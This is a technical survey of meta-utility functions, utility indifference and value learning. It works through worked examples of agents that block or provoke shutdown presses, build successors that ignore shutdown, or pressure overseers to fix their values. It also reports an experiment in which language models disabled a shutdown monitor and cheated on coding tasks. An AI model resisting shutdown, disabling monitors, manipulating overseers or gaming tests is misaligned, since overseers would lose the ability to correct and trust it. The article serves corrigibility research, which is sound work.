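# Meta-utility functions in value learning and utility indifference

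## What a meta-utility function is

A meta-utility function is a rule that combines several simple utility functions, so that what an agent wants depends on a further fact. That fact might be whether somebody has pressed a switch, or something the agent has to find out, such as which values are right. The idea belongs to the theory of rational agents and is mainly used to think about artificial agents whose makers may need to change the agents' goals later, or do not know how to write down the right goals in advance.

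The general definition is due to Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Meta-utility function*, a one-paragraph page on the reference site Arbital. Arbital's founders meant it as a successor to Wikipedia. The project ended in 2017, and in 2025 the team that runs the forum LessWrong moved its public pages to their own wiki, as they explained in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. (Stuart Armstrong had earlier used the phrase for a narrower scheme in *Proper value learning through indifference*.)

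### Utility and expected utility

A utility function gives every complete outcome a number, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. An agent seldom knows which outcome an act will bring, so it weights each outcome's utility by its probability given the act and adds up the results:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain. Leaving it gives an expected value of 0.6·0 + 0.4·10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

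Adding 100 to every utility changes the expected utilities from 5 and 4 to 105 and 104, so the choice stays the same. Multiplying every utility by a positive number doesn't change the choice either. Changing the relative spacing between the utilities can. If the three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8, they keep their order, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

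Adding a constant to the utility of every outcome doesn't change what an agent does, but adding it to only some outcomes can, if the agent has some influence over whether those outcomes occur. A bonus of 3 for every rainy outcome would not change the walker's choice, because it adds 1.8 to the expected utility of both options. It might well change the choice of a walker who could make it rain. Most of the problems with switches and buttons arise in this way, when an agent can influence whether it gets the added utility.

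### The wider term

Yudkowsky classes a meta-utility function as a kind of "preference framework". Arbital's *Preference framework* uses that term for any fixed algorithm that determines what an agent prefers among final outcomes, including one that updates or changes its answer along the way. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent acts as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Joining two utility functions with a switch is not guaranteed to produce preferences that satisfy these axioms, so Yudkowsky uses the broader term to avoid assuming that they do.

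A meta-utility function combines simple functions, called object-level utility functions. The active object-level function can change, but the rule for combining them stays fixed.

### Why the change has to be part of the goal

Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains why a designer can't give a capable enough agent a working off-switch just by writing a routine that suspends the program when someone presses a button. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips doesn't need a separate wish to survive in order to resist being switched off, because it can see that fewer paperclips will exist if it stops. If it can also rewrite its own code, and correctly predicts how the shutdown routine will affect future paperclip production, then deleting the routine is a good way to get more paperclips.

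The underlying idea is reflective consistency. An agent is reflectively consistent if, judging by its own goals, it does not want to rewrite its code or goals. Code that explicitly represents a goal and serves it well is reflectively consistent, but it stops being so if a routine that works against the goal is added and the goal is left unchanged. The remedy on Arbital is to change the goal as well, so that the agent wants to shut down after its shutdown button is pressed and would write the shutdown routine itself if it were missing.

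Reflective consistency is a fairly weak property. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky distinguishes it from the stronger requirement that an agent will only build successors that think as it does in the relevant respect. A satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected utility clears some threshold, is reflectively consistent because it would accept a plan to build another satisficer. It may also accept a plan to build a maximizer, if that plan clears the threshold too.

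In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved a version of the argument that agents guard their goals, and showed that it depends on how the agent evaluates its future. In their model, an action can also select the agent's next policy or utility function. Their "realistic" agent foresees the effects of such changes and judges the future by its current utility function. Every policy this agent adopts will still be optimal by its original utility function. An agent that ignores the effects of self-modification is indifferent to it and may damage itself by accident. An agent that scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment does best to install one that always returns the maximum value.

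Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility permanently to 1. The realistic agent declines to do so, since a later self with that utility function would have no reason to play good chess. This is reassuring if the agent's goal is right, but an agent with the wrong goal would also resist designers who try to correct it. They also note that if learning works by altering the agent's initial utility function, a realistic agent has an incentive to turn itself into a non-learner.

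So the prediction that an agent will remove its shutdown code applies only to agents that foresee the effects of self-modification and judge them by their present goals. With a meta-utility function, such an agent can protect its goal and still accept the intended change, because the structure it protects already includes that change.

A designer might instead keep the original goal and add penalties for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) consider this generally unsatisfactory in *Corrigibility*, named for an agent's disposition to accept or assist correction and shutdown by its makers. A penalty leaves the agent's motive for the penalized behavior in place, so the agent has a reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding penalties to fixing a bread-burning toaster by installing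 a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

### A goal that depends on a switch, and a goal that depends on an unknown fact

The switch form needs two object-level functions, U_N for normal work and U_S for shutting down safely. The compound utility function U equals U_N in outcomes where nobody presses the button and U_S in outcomes where somebody does.

In the other form, the deciding fact is already settled but the agent does not know it. The agent has a probability distribution over utility functions, written ΔU, and is said to have "moral uncertainty". Philosophers usually use that phrase for a person's doubt about which moral theory is true, but in Arbital's *Moral uncertainty* it means only that an agent's utility function takes different values in different possible worlds.

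The example there is deliberately arbitrary. If Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy, a piece of cake is worth €8 to the agent, and if Kennedy shot Oswald, it is worth €10 (the euro sign marks units of utility, not money). This gives the agent a reason to study political history, though it will never be completely sure of the answer, but only if there is something else to eat. Suppose the agent is 90 percent confident that Oswald did it, and a biscuit is worth €9 in either case. The cake's expected utility is 0.9·8 + 0.1·10 = 8.2, so the agent takes the biscuit and gets 9. If it could learn the truth first, it would take the biscuit if Oswald did it and the cake otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.9·9 + 0.1·10 = 9.1. The research is therefore worth up to 0.1. Without the biscuit, the agent would eat the cake either way, so the research would have no value to it.

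That is why moral uncertainty has to be resolvable by some conceivable observation if it is to work as uncertainty. Arbital makes the point with a fair quantum coin, flipped inside a sealed box that explosives then destroy. The right utility function is U_1 if the coin came up heads and U_2 if it came up tails. An agent that sees no way of ever finding out will behave from then on as if it had one fixed utility function:

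0.5·U_1 + 0.5·U_2

Suppose option A is worth 10 under U_1 and 0 under U_2, option B is the reverse, and option C is worth 6 under both. The averages are 5, 5 and 6, so the agent chooses C and keeps choosing it. If the box had survived, the agent would have given up as much as 4 units to look inside, because knowing the result would let it pick an option worth 10.

The average also depends on how the two functions are scaled relative to each other. Tripling U_2 does not change the preferences it represents, but it raises B to 15 and C to 12 in the mixture, so the agent now chooses B. A designer who combines utility functions therefore has to decide how much a unit of one counts relative to a unit of the other, because neither function determines this.

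The agent is looking for the ideal target of ΔU. Yudkowsky's *Ideal target* defines this term in two ways. One is whatever U really is in the world the agent inhabits. The other is the probability-weighted average of U that the agent would arrive at once it had taken in all the evidence it could get. If chocolate has a utility of €8 where the sky is blue and €5 where it is not, the ideal target gives chocolate €8 under either definition, because anyone can check the sky.

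In the coin case, the two wordings rank the options differently. If the coin came up heads, the value in the actual world is U_1, which ranks option A first. All the accessible evidence leaves the probability of heads at one half, so the evidence wording gives the average, which ranks option C first. Only the evidence wording describes something the agent could ever act on, and it is better for predicting what an agent with a given ΔU will end up doing. Let T be the ideal target under the evidence wording. Even T is correct only relative to the meta-utility function. For example, if the designers made the value of cake depend on an irrelevant murder, the agent will investigate the murder to learn what cake is worth.

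### What goes wrong with the plain compound

The compound of U_N and U_S is an ordinary utility function. A complete outcome includes whether anyone pressed the button, so the compound gives each complete outcome one number. An agent that maximizes the compound can satisfy all the usual axioms of utility theory, and it has a reason to keep its shutdown behavior when it rewrites itself.

The difficulty is that such an agent also compares outcomes across the two cases. Soares and colleagues study this in a model where the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If they press it, shutting down gives the agent a utility of c_high and anything else gives it the smaller amount c_low. The size of c_high is arbitrary for U_S alone, because adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the preferences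 it represents, but it matters a good deal in the compound utility function.

Suppose an agent gets utility 10 from normal work and 2 from being shut down, and the programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5. The agent can block the button, which lowers the utility of normal work to 9 and the probability of a press to 0.1. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.5·10 + 0.5·2 = 6, and blocking it has 0.9·9 + 0.1·2 = 8.3, so the agent blocks it. Now suppose shutdown has utility 15, and the agent can provoke the programmers, which also lowers the utility of normal work to 9 but raises the probability of a press to 0.9. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.5·10 + 0.5·15 = 12.5, and provoking the programmers has 0.1·9 + 0.9·15 = 14.4, so the agent provokes them.

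| Agent's first action | Chance of a press | Value of normal work | Expected utility, shutdown worth 2 | Shutdown worth 9 | Shutdown worth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 10 | 6 | **9.5** | 12.5 |
| Block it | 0.1 | 9 | **8.3** | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| Provoke a press | 0.9 | 9 | 2.7 | 9.0 | **14.4** |

Theorems 1 and 2 of Soares and colleagues generalize these results. Theorem 1 concerns an action that is worse than the default for normal work but makes a press less likely. There is always a threshold ζ such that the agent prefers this action whenever c_high is below ζ. Write v for the value of normal work after the interference, χ for what the interference costs, p for the chance of no press under the default, and δ for the amount by which the interference changes that chance. Then

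ζ = v − p·χ/δ

which in the example is 9 − 0.5·1/0.4 = 7.75. Theorem 2 is the mirror image, for costly actions that make a press more likely. Its threshold is v + p·χ/δ, here 10.25, and the agent provokes a press whenever c_high is above it. Between 7.75 and 10.25 neither kind of interference pays.

Provocation may be the more dangerous failure. An agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers press it. But some actions that fit the theorems' description are benign. For example, an agent might spend extra effort making a subsidiary program obey shutdown commands, which might reassure the programmers enough that they don't press the button.

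A more general theorem, published by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in 2024, suggests that this is not limited to models with one number for shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the theorem for an agent that can leave a button alone, try to prevent a press, or press the button itself. If the agent prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it has the opposite preference, it will press the button. Thornley does not assume a compound formula, but he does assume, among other things, that preferences are transitive, that the agent plans by working backward from its predicted later choices, and that it has no intrinsic preference about whether it has tampered with the button.

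Thorstad doubts the assumption about tampering. A dog may want to eat something foul and still drop it on command. Similarly, an agent that respects human wishes need not be indifferent to defying a request to shut down. (The request may also persuade the agent that carrying on would be a mistake, which raises the separate question of deference to people.) The model of Soares and colleagues can represent a dislike of tampering as a larger cost χ. If blocking costs 4 instead of 1 and shutdown is worth 2, the agent leaves the button alone, which scores 6 against 5.6 for blocking. If shutdown is worth 0, the agent blocks again, since blocking scores 5.4 against 5. A finite aversion to tampering therefore helps, but how much depends on what the agent stands to lose by shutting down.

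A well-chosen c_high can stop the agent from interfering with the button, but the same value may fail when the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues set c_high equal to the most utility available without a press, which is 10 in the example. A rough match is enough when interference loses the agent a lot of utility, but the safe range narrows as that loss shrinks. With a loss of 0.1, the range is only 9.775 to 10.025. If the agent's prospects improve until normal work is worth 20, and blocking the button again loses 1, the lower threshold rises to 17.75 and an agent with c_high fixed at 10 will block the button. Armstrong's proposal of utility indifference therefore replaces the fixed number with a compensating term that changes with the agent's expectations.

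## Switching between two utility functions when a button is pressed

Utility indifference is meant to produce an agent that neither causes nor prevents a button press, and that keeps its switching behavior even if it can rewrite its own code. Soares and colleagues also want any machines or programs the agent builds to obey shutdown, and the agent to maximize U_N the rest of the time.

### Armstrong's construction

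The original proposal, in Armstrong's report *Utility indifference* (2010), had only one utility function. The report starts with an AI whose makers can edit its utility function u but do not fully understand it. Someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against people. An AI that planned to turn against people would first try to take control of the explosives or the person. If it were indifferent to the explosion, it would have no reason to do this.

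Armstrong ties the explosion to a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, which comes out as 1 (explosion, nearly certain) or 0 (no explosion). He sorts the possible worlds in which X takes place into sets that share the same history up to X. Let E be one such set, with E_1 the worlds in it where X = 1 and E_0 those where X = 0. The new utility function v equals u everywhere except in E_1, where

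v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E_1) + U(E_0)

Here U(E_1) is the expected value of u given that the actual world is in E_1. If the explosion is worth 0 after some history and survival is worth 50, every exploded world with that history gains 50. After a different history where survival is worth 80, each exploded world gains 80. Both outcomes of X then have the same expected value, so the AI's decisions before X do not depend on how likely the explosion is.

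The correction must vary with the history. *Utility vs Probability*, a later forum post on the method, gives the example of a coin flip that someone the AI dislikes may bet on. A single constant can make heads and tails equally good on average, but once that person has bet on heads, the AI will prefer tails.

Armstrong wants X to be something like a quantum measurement so that the AI can't change its probability. Another, technical reason is that the correction would involve dividing zero by zero if the AI found out in advance that X could not come out as 0. The AI is indifferent only to how X turns out, so it may still care whether X takes place at all. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds this gap in a simple version of the scheme, where the agent's compensation is whatever it expects on reaching the button. Such an agent can still have a reason to take a route that avoids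 the button, or to turn itself into an agent without one.

Arbital attributes a different formula to the 2010 report. In that formula, the utility after a press is U_S plus an offset θ, which equals the maximum expected utility available under U_N minus the maximum available under U_S. The report itself has no second utility function and no maximum over actions, and it makes a separate correction for each shared history.

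### The version with two utility functions

Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to their three-step model. Let a_1 be the agent's first action, before the programmers decide about the button. The agent's utility is U_N if there is no press and U_S + f(a_1) if there is one, with

f(a_1) = E[U_N | no press; a_1] − E[U_S | press; a_1]

Since f depends only on the first action, it adds the same amount to every option the agent has after a press. The agent therefore chooses among those options exactly as a U_S-maximizer would, and it shuts down (Theorem 3).

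Before the button is pressed, the compensation term f(a_1) removes any reason for the agent to influence whether it is pressed. If the button is pressed, the agent's expected utility is E[U_S | press; a_1] + f(a_1). The U_S term cancels with the one in f(a_1), leaving E[U_N | no press; a_1], which is also the expected utility if the button is not pressed. The agent therefore assigns a_1 the same value whatever the probability of a press, and will not give up any U_N to change that probability (Theorem 4).

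In the earlier example, shutdown was worth 2 and normal work was worth 10, or 9 if the agent interfered with the button. Leaving the button alone now gives f = 8 and scores 0.5·10 + 0.5·(2 + 8) = 10. Blocking it gives f = 7 and scores 0.9·9 + 0.1·(2 + 7) = 9. Provoking a press also scores 9. If normal work becomes worth 20, f rises too.

Until it learns whether the button has been pressed, this agent acts exactly like a U_N-maximizer that is certain the button will not be pressed (Theorem 5), though its actual beliefs are still accurate. *Utility vs Probability* explains that a change in utilities can have the same effect on choices as a change in beliefs. If an AI can't influence X, doubling all its utilities in worlds where X happens leads to the same choices as doubling the odds of X. Indifference is the extreme case, in which worlds where the button is pressed get no weight.

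### Arranging a press after bad news

This imitation of a false belief causes the first of the two main failures. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss worth 10 under U_N if it lands heads and 0 if tails. The agent can watch the toss, which has an expected utility of 5, or build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press; a_1] is 10. After tails the agent shuts down, but the compensation makes that outcome worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm.

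An agent that can't reach the button might commit itself to provoking a press whenever it is unlucky. It would also want to remove anything that leads to a press after good news. For example, if the programmers tend to shut the agent down when it gets something that a flawed U_N rates very highly, the agent has a reason to change the programmers. Soares and colleagues compare this with David Lewis's complaint that evidential decision theory, which rates an act by what it would be evidence for, recommends "managing the news".

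A critic had already raised a similar objection to Armstrong's 2010 scheme. Suppose a lottery ticket loses 1 with probability 0.99 and gains 99 with probability 0.01, so its expected value is 0. An agent that is indifferent to dying could buy a ticket and arrange to be killed if it loses. It would then survive only if it won, so the plan seems to be worth 99. Armstrong replied that his correction compares only worlds with the same history up to X. By the time the detonator fires, the ticket has lost whether or not the explosives go off, so the compensation for dying is only the value of surviving with a losing ticket. The critic accepted this. But the trick works against the formula of Soares and colleagues, because f depends only on the first action, not on how the coin landed.

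### Successors that do not shut down

The other main failure is that the agent may build machinery that ignores the button. Suppose it has to write software for heavy machinery. Making the machinery halt safely after a press takes a little extra effort, so normal work is worth 9.9 instead of 10. Under U_S, a safe halt is worth 0 and machinery that doesn't halt is worth −1,000. If the machinery halts, f is 9.9 and a press is worth 0 + 9.9 = 9.9. If it doesn't, f is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 and a press is worth −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. The agent therefore builds machinery that doesn't halt. By Theorem 6, it will do so however little effort this saves and however much damage it causes.

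The same reasoning applies when the agent rewrites itself, so it will not sacrifice anything to keep its own shutdown code. Anything that makes shutdown go worse also increases the offset θ that compensates for it. Arbital credits Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein with this argument against θ, and draws the lesson "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." If the agent ignores future increases in θ, it avoids this problem but becomes inconsistent over time, because it will disapprove of the offsets its later selves use.

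Soares and colleagues think this failure is harder to repair than the coin problem. They want the agent to behave like a U_N-maximizer before the button is pressed, and a U_N-maximizer has no reason to devote resources to shutdown. It is also unclear how much the agent should devote to it. An agent that put protecting its shutdown behavior above everything else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

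### Attempts at repair

One alternative is to give U_N and U_S fixed weights, such as 0.75 and 0.25, whatever the real chance of a press. Arbital's counterexample is an asteroid that has a 99 percent chance of hitting Earth. The agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and then acts as if this had cut the chance of impact to 25 percent. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered a rule that selects a "stable action", meaning one that is best when the chance of a press is fixed at the value that action produces. The asteroid case may have no stable action. If a press is unlikely, committing to press after an impact looks best. But that commitment makes a press 99 percent likely, and then the opposite commitment looks better.

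Armstrong's later formula changes what the compensation is measured against. Suppose that a press almost always takes effect but has a tiny chance of doing nothing. The agent maximizes U_S + C after a press that takes effect and U_N in every other case, with

C = E[U_N | press without effect] − E[U_S | press with effect]

This solves the coin problem. If the agent builds the arm, the button is pressed only after tails, when the agent would get 0 from U_N even if the press had no effect. The compensation therefore makes an effective press worth 0 too, so building the arm has an expected utility of 0.5·10 + 0.5·0 = 5, the same as watching. If the work of building the arm lowers its expected utility at all, the agent will not build it.

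The successor problem remains, however, because U_S still cancels out of the expected utility. Disobedient machinery still scores 10 and obedient machinery 9.9. Soares and colleagues mention a version of indifference by Armstrong that avoids this failure but makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. The formula with C also leads to bad gambles. For example, the agent would accept a bet in which it gains 1 if the switch never takes effect and loses 1,000 if it does.

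The agent can also gain by tampering with its own expectations, since these determine C. Before an expected press, it has an incentive to become too optimistic about U_N and too pessimistic about U_S. Armstrong added a second layer of compensation to make the agent indifferent to how such changes affect the first layer. The second layer is zero if the agent's ways of estimating are unbiased in sequence, meaning that each one expects the next one's estimate to equal its own on average.

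Another approach is to replace conditional expectations with causal ones. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call this causal indifference and credit it to Taylor. The agent maximizes

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

where do(press) means that something from outside sets the button to "pressed" and leaves everything earlier as it was. Building an arm can no longer make heads more likely, so both options in the coin example score 5 (counting shutdown as 0). And since nothing cancels U_S, disobedient machinery now scores 10 − 1,000 = −990.

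| Rule | Watch the coin | Build the arm | Obedient machinery | Disobedient machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues' formula | 5 | **10** | 9.9 | **10** |
| Armstrong's later formula | 5 | 5 | 9.9 | **10** |
| Causal indifference | 5 | 5 | **9.9** | −990 |

The scale of U_S matters again under this rule. If disobedient machinery were worth −0.05 after a press instead of −1,000, it would score 9.95 and the agent would build it. In Carey and Everitt's theorem, the designer therefore has to make the penalty for failing to shut down large enough.

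The theorem also assumes that the agent's indifference leaves the human "vigilant", meaning that the human asks for shutdown whenever, given the available information, it would be better than letting the agent continue. Causal indifference does nothing to make the human vigilant. If the agent notices a dangerous fault that the programmers have missed, and telling them would lower its utility by 0.1, it has no reason to tell them. Arbital also reports a suspicion that such an agent may misjudge the real world because it ignores what a press is correlated with. People usually press a shutdown button because something has gone wrong, but under do(press) the press is not evidence of anything.

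### Proposals that change more than the compensation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) first lets the agent refuse any change to its goal without giving anything up. Every action then has a refusing form and an accepting form, and the agent has no reason to sacrifice anything to prevent changes in some other way. Hudson then gives the agent a new goal, under which the reward for an action is the value that the original goal assigns to the action's refusing form, plus a small bonus if the agent chooses the accepting form. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses, before the action has any consequences, and it gives no weight to later rewards.

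Suppose going straight to a target is worth 10 if the agent refuses shutdown, and a detour to disable the shutdown signal is worth 9. If accepting shutdown adds a bonus of 1, the same plans are worth 11 and 10 when the agent accepts, so it goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown if the signal comes. In the coin example, the agent gains nothing by building the arm, because it values doing so as if it would refuse the press.

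Hudson tested this in a small simulated grid where the shutdown signal came 90 percent of the time. Agents trained with this method accepted shutdown in 89 percent of runs in one setting and 92 percent in another, while agents trained in other ways did so in less than 10 percent. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. Telling the models to pursue the transformed goal cut the rate at which they disabled the monitor from 73 to 1 percent. They still cheated about 92 percent of the time, as expected, because the method makes an agent accept correction without improving its original goal.

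The method depends on interference having some downside for the agent, because the new goal does not strictly discourage blocking updates when doing so has no downside. The basic form also does not solve the successor problem, since obedient machinery still scores 0.1 lower. Hudson's extension subtracts a penalty, larger than any possible gain, for each action on a known list of those that create agents without the same property. Hudson does not offer a general way to draw up that list.

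*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five utilities instead of balancing U_N against U_S. They cover deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent maximizes their weighted sum, with weights α_1 to α_5 chosen so that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on a safety utility. The deference utility is +1 for waiting for a human's approval and −1 for acting without it or switching off unasked. If its weight α_1 is 1, acting without approval lowers the sum by 2 compared with waiting. If the task utility runs from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 0.01, a better task result can add at most 0.2.

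A drawback is that the agent waits for approval before every action. Nayebi deals with successors by stipulating that every program the agent creates inherits the five utilities unchanged. Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can rewrite the agent, no general procedure can decide whether the rewritten agent will ever misbehave, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

The theorem for many steps also applies only to agents that discount the future heavily. It requires three safety margins to exceed 2·B_max·γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of the next step's reward relative to the present one and B_max is the largest total the weighted utilities can reach. One of the margins is smaller than α_4, while B_max is larger than 4·α_4 because the first three weights are all larger than α_4, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent with such a low γ has much less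 reason to protect its future, and Hudson's agent, with γ = 0, has none.

### Whether the switch is the right problem

Thorstad argues for restating the shutdown problem for particular circumstances C. In C, the agent should shut down on request and not try to prevent requests, and otherwise it should pursue its goals competently. For arguments about existential risk, C covers only cases in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad also drops the requirement that the agent must not cause shutdown requests, since it might be good for an agent about to do great harm to encourage one.

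Part of his reason is that some solutions reduce an agent's performance too much. His example is a method by Thornley and others that trains agents to have no preference between histories of different lengths. In one small grid game, the agent can press a button that extends the game from two steps to five and lets it collect more coins. An agent trained this way chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long game offers.

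Thorstad's version is a weaker requirement than indifference, and a designer could accept an agent that cares about the button in harmless situations. But someone has to be able to tell when C holds. A shutdown button is most useful when the agent's goal or world model is wrong, which is also when the agent is most likely to misjudge whether it is about to cause a catastrophe. If the agent can't reliably recognize C, it must also avoid interfering with the button in many situations where C doesn't hold.

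A commenter on the Arbital page raises a different objection, that indifference gives an agent no intellectual humility and treats only some of the symptoms of lacking it. The commenter had understood the study of corrigibility to rest on the intuition that corrigibility follows from some kind of intellectual humility, which nobody yet knows how to model. The commenter thinks an agent could handle the switch properly if it had a sound way of dealing with uncertainty about values, or if it adopted its users' preferences about when it should shut down.

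The failures above partly support this complaint. An indifferent agent doesn't resist a press, but it doesn't treat the press as a sign that it may be mistaken, and it won't give up anything to help people correct it. Soares and colleagues say that the ideal system would understand that it may be flawed, but that they are not close to being able to formalize one. They chose the button as a small model for studying bad incentives and don't expect anyone to attach one to a real agent.

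Arbital uses this model because a switch is, it argues, the simplest example of a utility function that depends on an observation. An agent that learns its values from people also has a goal that depends on what it observes, and a careless design gives it a reason to influence what those people say.

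## Learning a utility function from evidence

Value learning means designing an agent to find out what it should want, usually from what people say and do. Such an agent has an uncertain meta-utility function, ΔU.

### Dewey's agent

The formal version that later authors build on comes from Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. Dewey's agent considers complete histories, each a record of everything it does and observes from start to finish. It picks the action a with the highest value of

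V(a) = Σ_h P(h | past, a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

The outer sum runs over the histories h that might follow the action. The inner sum runs over the candidate utility functions, each weighted by the probability that it is correct given that history.

*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post on Dewey's paper, gives the example of a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich and doesn't know whether the customer is at home or at work. Suppose the two are equally likely, the right destination has utility 10 and the wrong one 0, and checking reduces utility by 1. If the drone flies home without checking, there is one possible history, and at the end of it the two utility functions still have weights of one half, so the action scores 0.5·10 + 0.5·0 = 5. Checking can lead to two histories. In one the drone learns "home" and flies home, and in the other it learns "work" and flies there. At the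 end of each, the correct function has weight 1, so each history scores 10 − 1 = 9. Checking therefore scores 9, and the drone chooses it over flying home directly.

It matters that the weights come from the end of the history. A drone that scored everything by its current half-and-half mixture would rate both destinations at 5 whatever it learned, so checking would score 4 and look like a waste.

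Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent they studied, which judges the future by its later utility functions, does best by installing a function that always returns the maximum. Dewey's agent also judges the future by later utility functions, but it can't do this because the rule P(U | h) is a fixed part of its definition. Overwriting its own memory changes the weights only if the rule specifies that change. The inner sum gives each history a single number, so the formula amounts to one fixed utility function over histories.

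No real agent could go through every possible history, but one that looks only N steps ahead will want to rewrite itself to look N − 1 steps ahead next time, then N − 2, so that its later selves keep working for the same period. A commenter on the post compares this agent to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due after that. In two years, the hedonist will start worrying about repayment, which spoils the plan, so the hedonist would like to prevent the worrying.

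### Finding out a fact or arranging an answer

Dewey's formula does not specify P(U | h), and most of the difficulty is in choosing it. Suppose an agent can achieve a utility of 10 if its goal is V_1 and 4 if its goal is V_2, and work on one goal has no value under the other. An overseer is equally likely to name either goal, but the agent can make the overseer say V_1 by giving up 1 unit of utility.

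If the overseer's answer defines the goal, asking honestly has an expected utility of 0.5·10 + 0.5·4 = 7. Forcing the answer has a utility of 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent forces it.

Now suppose that the correct goal is a fixed fact, which an honest answer would reveal. Asking honestly is still worth 7, but the agent learns nothing from a forced answer. It then pursues V_1, which has the higher expected score, and gets 0 if V_2 is right. Forcing an answer is therefore worth 0.5·10 + 0.5·0 − 1 = 4, which is less than the 5 the agent would expect without asking.

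A commenter on Armstrong's post *Learning values versus indifference* (2017) describes this as the difference between treating people's words as truth and treating them as evidence. An AI that identifies morality with presses of a button will try to press the button itself, but an AI with a causal model in which morality is only one of several causes of presses won't. The commenter says Dewey's agent is the second kind, but adds that nobody knows how to write down the world model it needs.

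In the comments on *Proper value learning through indifference*, Armstrong and another commenter argued about whether ordinary probabilistic reasoning already solves this problem. The commenter held that it does, because an agent can't change a fact by manipulating the evidence for it, unless the fact depends on that evidence. If people's preferences cause their statements, then a statement made under pressure is weak evidence of their preferences. Armstrong replied that nobody has a good rule for such updates. If the rule is that something is bad if and only if a human says so, an agent can avoid ever concluding that something is bad by killing all humans. A designer would want the rule to refer to what people would say "freely, unpressured and unmanipulated", and would then have to define those words. The commenter thought it would be enough to describe one environment free of pressure.

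So they disagreed mainly about whether a designer can specify the fixed fact. A third participant thought specifying it would take a very mature AI, and that with a young AI it is much easier to refer to an input field the programmers control. But the AI can affect an input field, so the bad incentive returns.

### Cake or Death

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, uses "motivated value selection" to describe cases where an agent's current values partly determine its future ones because the agent manipulates whatever it learns from. An agent that learns by asking questions can do this subtly by choosing whom to ask, or by waiting until they are tired. An agent that generalizes from simple examples could exploit the fact that people react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person and to pushing someone in front of the train. The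 two cases are formally similar, so the agent could present whichever one elicits the response it wants.

Armstrong's main examples first appeared in a forum post, *Cake, or death!* (2012), which takes its title from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. In the post, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer, whose answer will tell it with certainty which to value.

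In the naive version, the agent judges its future actions by its current mixture of utility functions, which values a cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5. Asking leads to each outcome half the time, so it scores 1. Causing the three deaths without asking scores 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. The drone that sees no point in checking makes the same mistake. With Dewey's scoring, asking is worth 0.5·1 + 0.5·3 = 2, so the agent asks.

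That repair fails in the sophisticated version. The agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", but its rule changes the weights only when it hears the answer. If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, the weights stay at one half and three deaths are still worth 1.5. Armstrong compares this to a child who knows his mother will forbid a cookie and takes it without asking because it isn't wrong until she says so.

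To rule this out, Armstrong requires that no action a changes the expected probability that a utility function u is correct:

E[P(u is correct) | a] = P(u is correct)

Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics", after the rule that a rational agent's current probability for a claim equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. The agent can still learn a great deal from a question, but only if it can't predict the answer. For example, if it knows that the programmer would say "cake", it must value cake before asking.

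Even this condition isn't enough when a statement mixes values and facts. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing (cake or death) but only one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. If it makes three of the easy thing, which has a one-half chance of being right, its expected utility is 0.5·3 = 1.5. Now suppose a reliable source is about to tell it that the right thing is the hard one. If the agent listens, it will make one of the right thing, worth 1. Cake and death each still have a one-half chance of being right, so the condition holds, but the agent would rather not listen. Armstrong therefore requires the same equality to hold given any fact h, such as "cake is easy", so that the agent gains nothing by not listening.

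Armstrong introduced the mixed case in *Value learning: ultra-sophisticated Cake or Death* (2014). A commenter on the post asked why an agent would ever want to avoid true information. Armstrong answered that value-learning agents do not follow a utility function. The commenter replied that, as they read the original value-learning paper, such agents do follow one, and that updating concerns beliefs.

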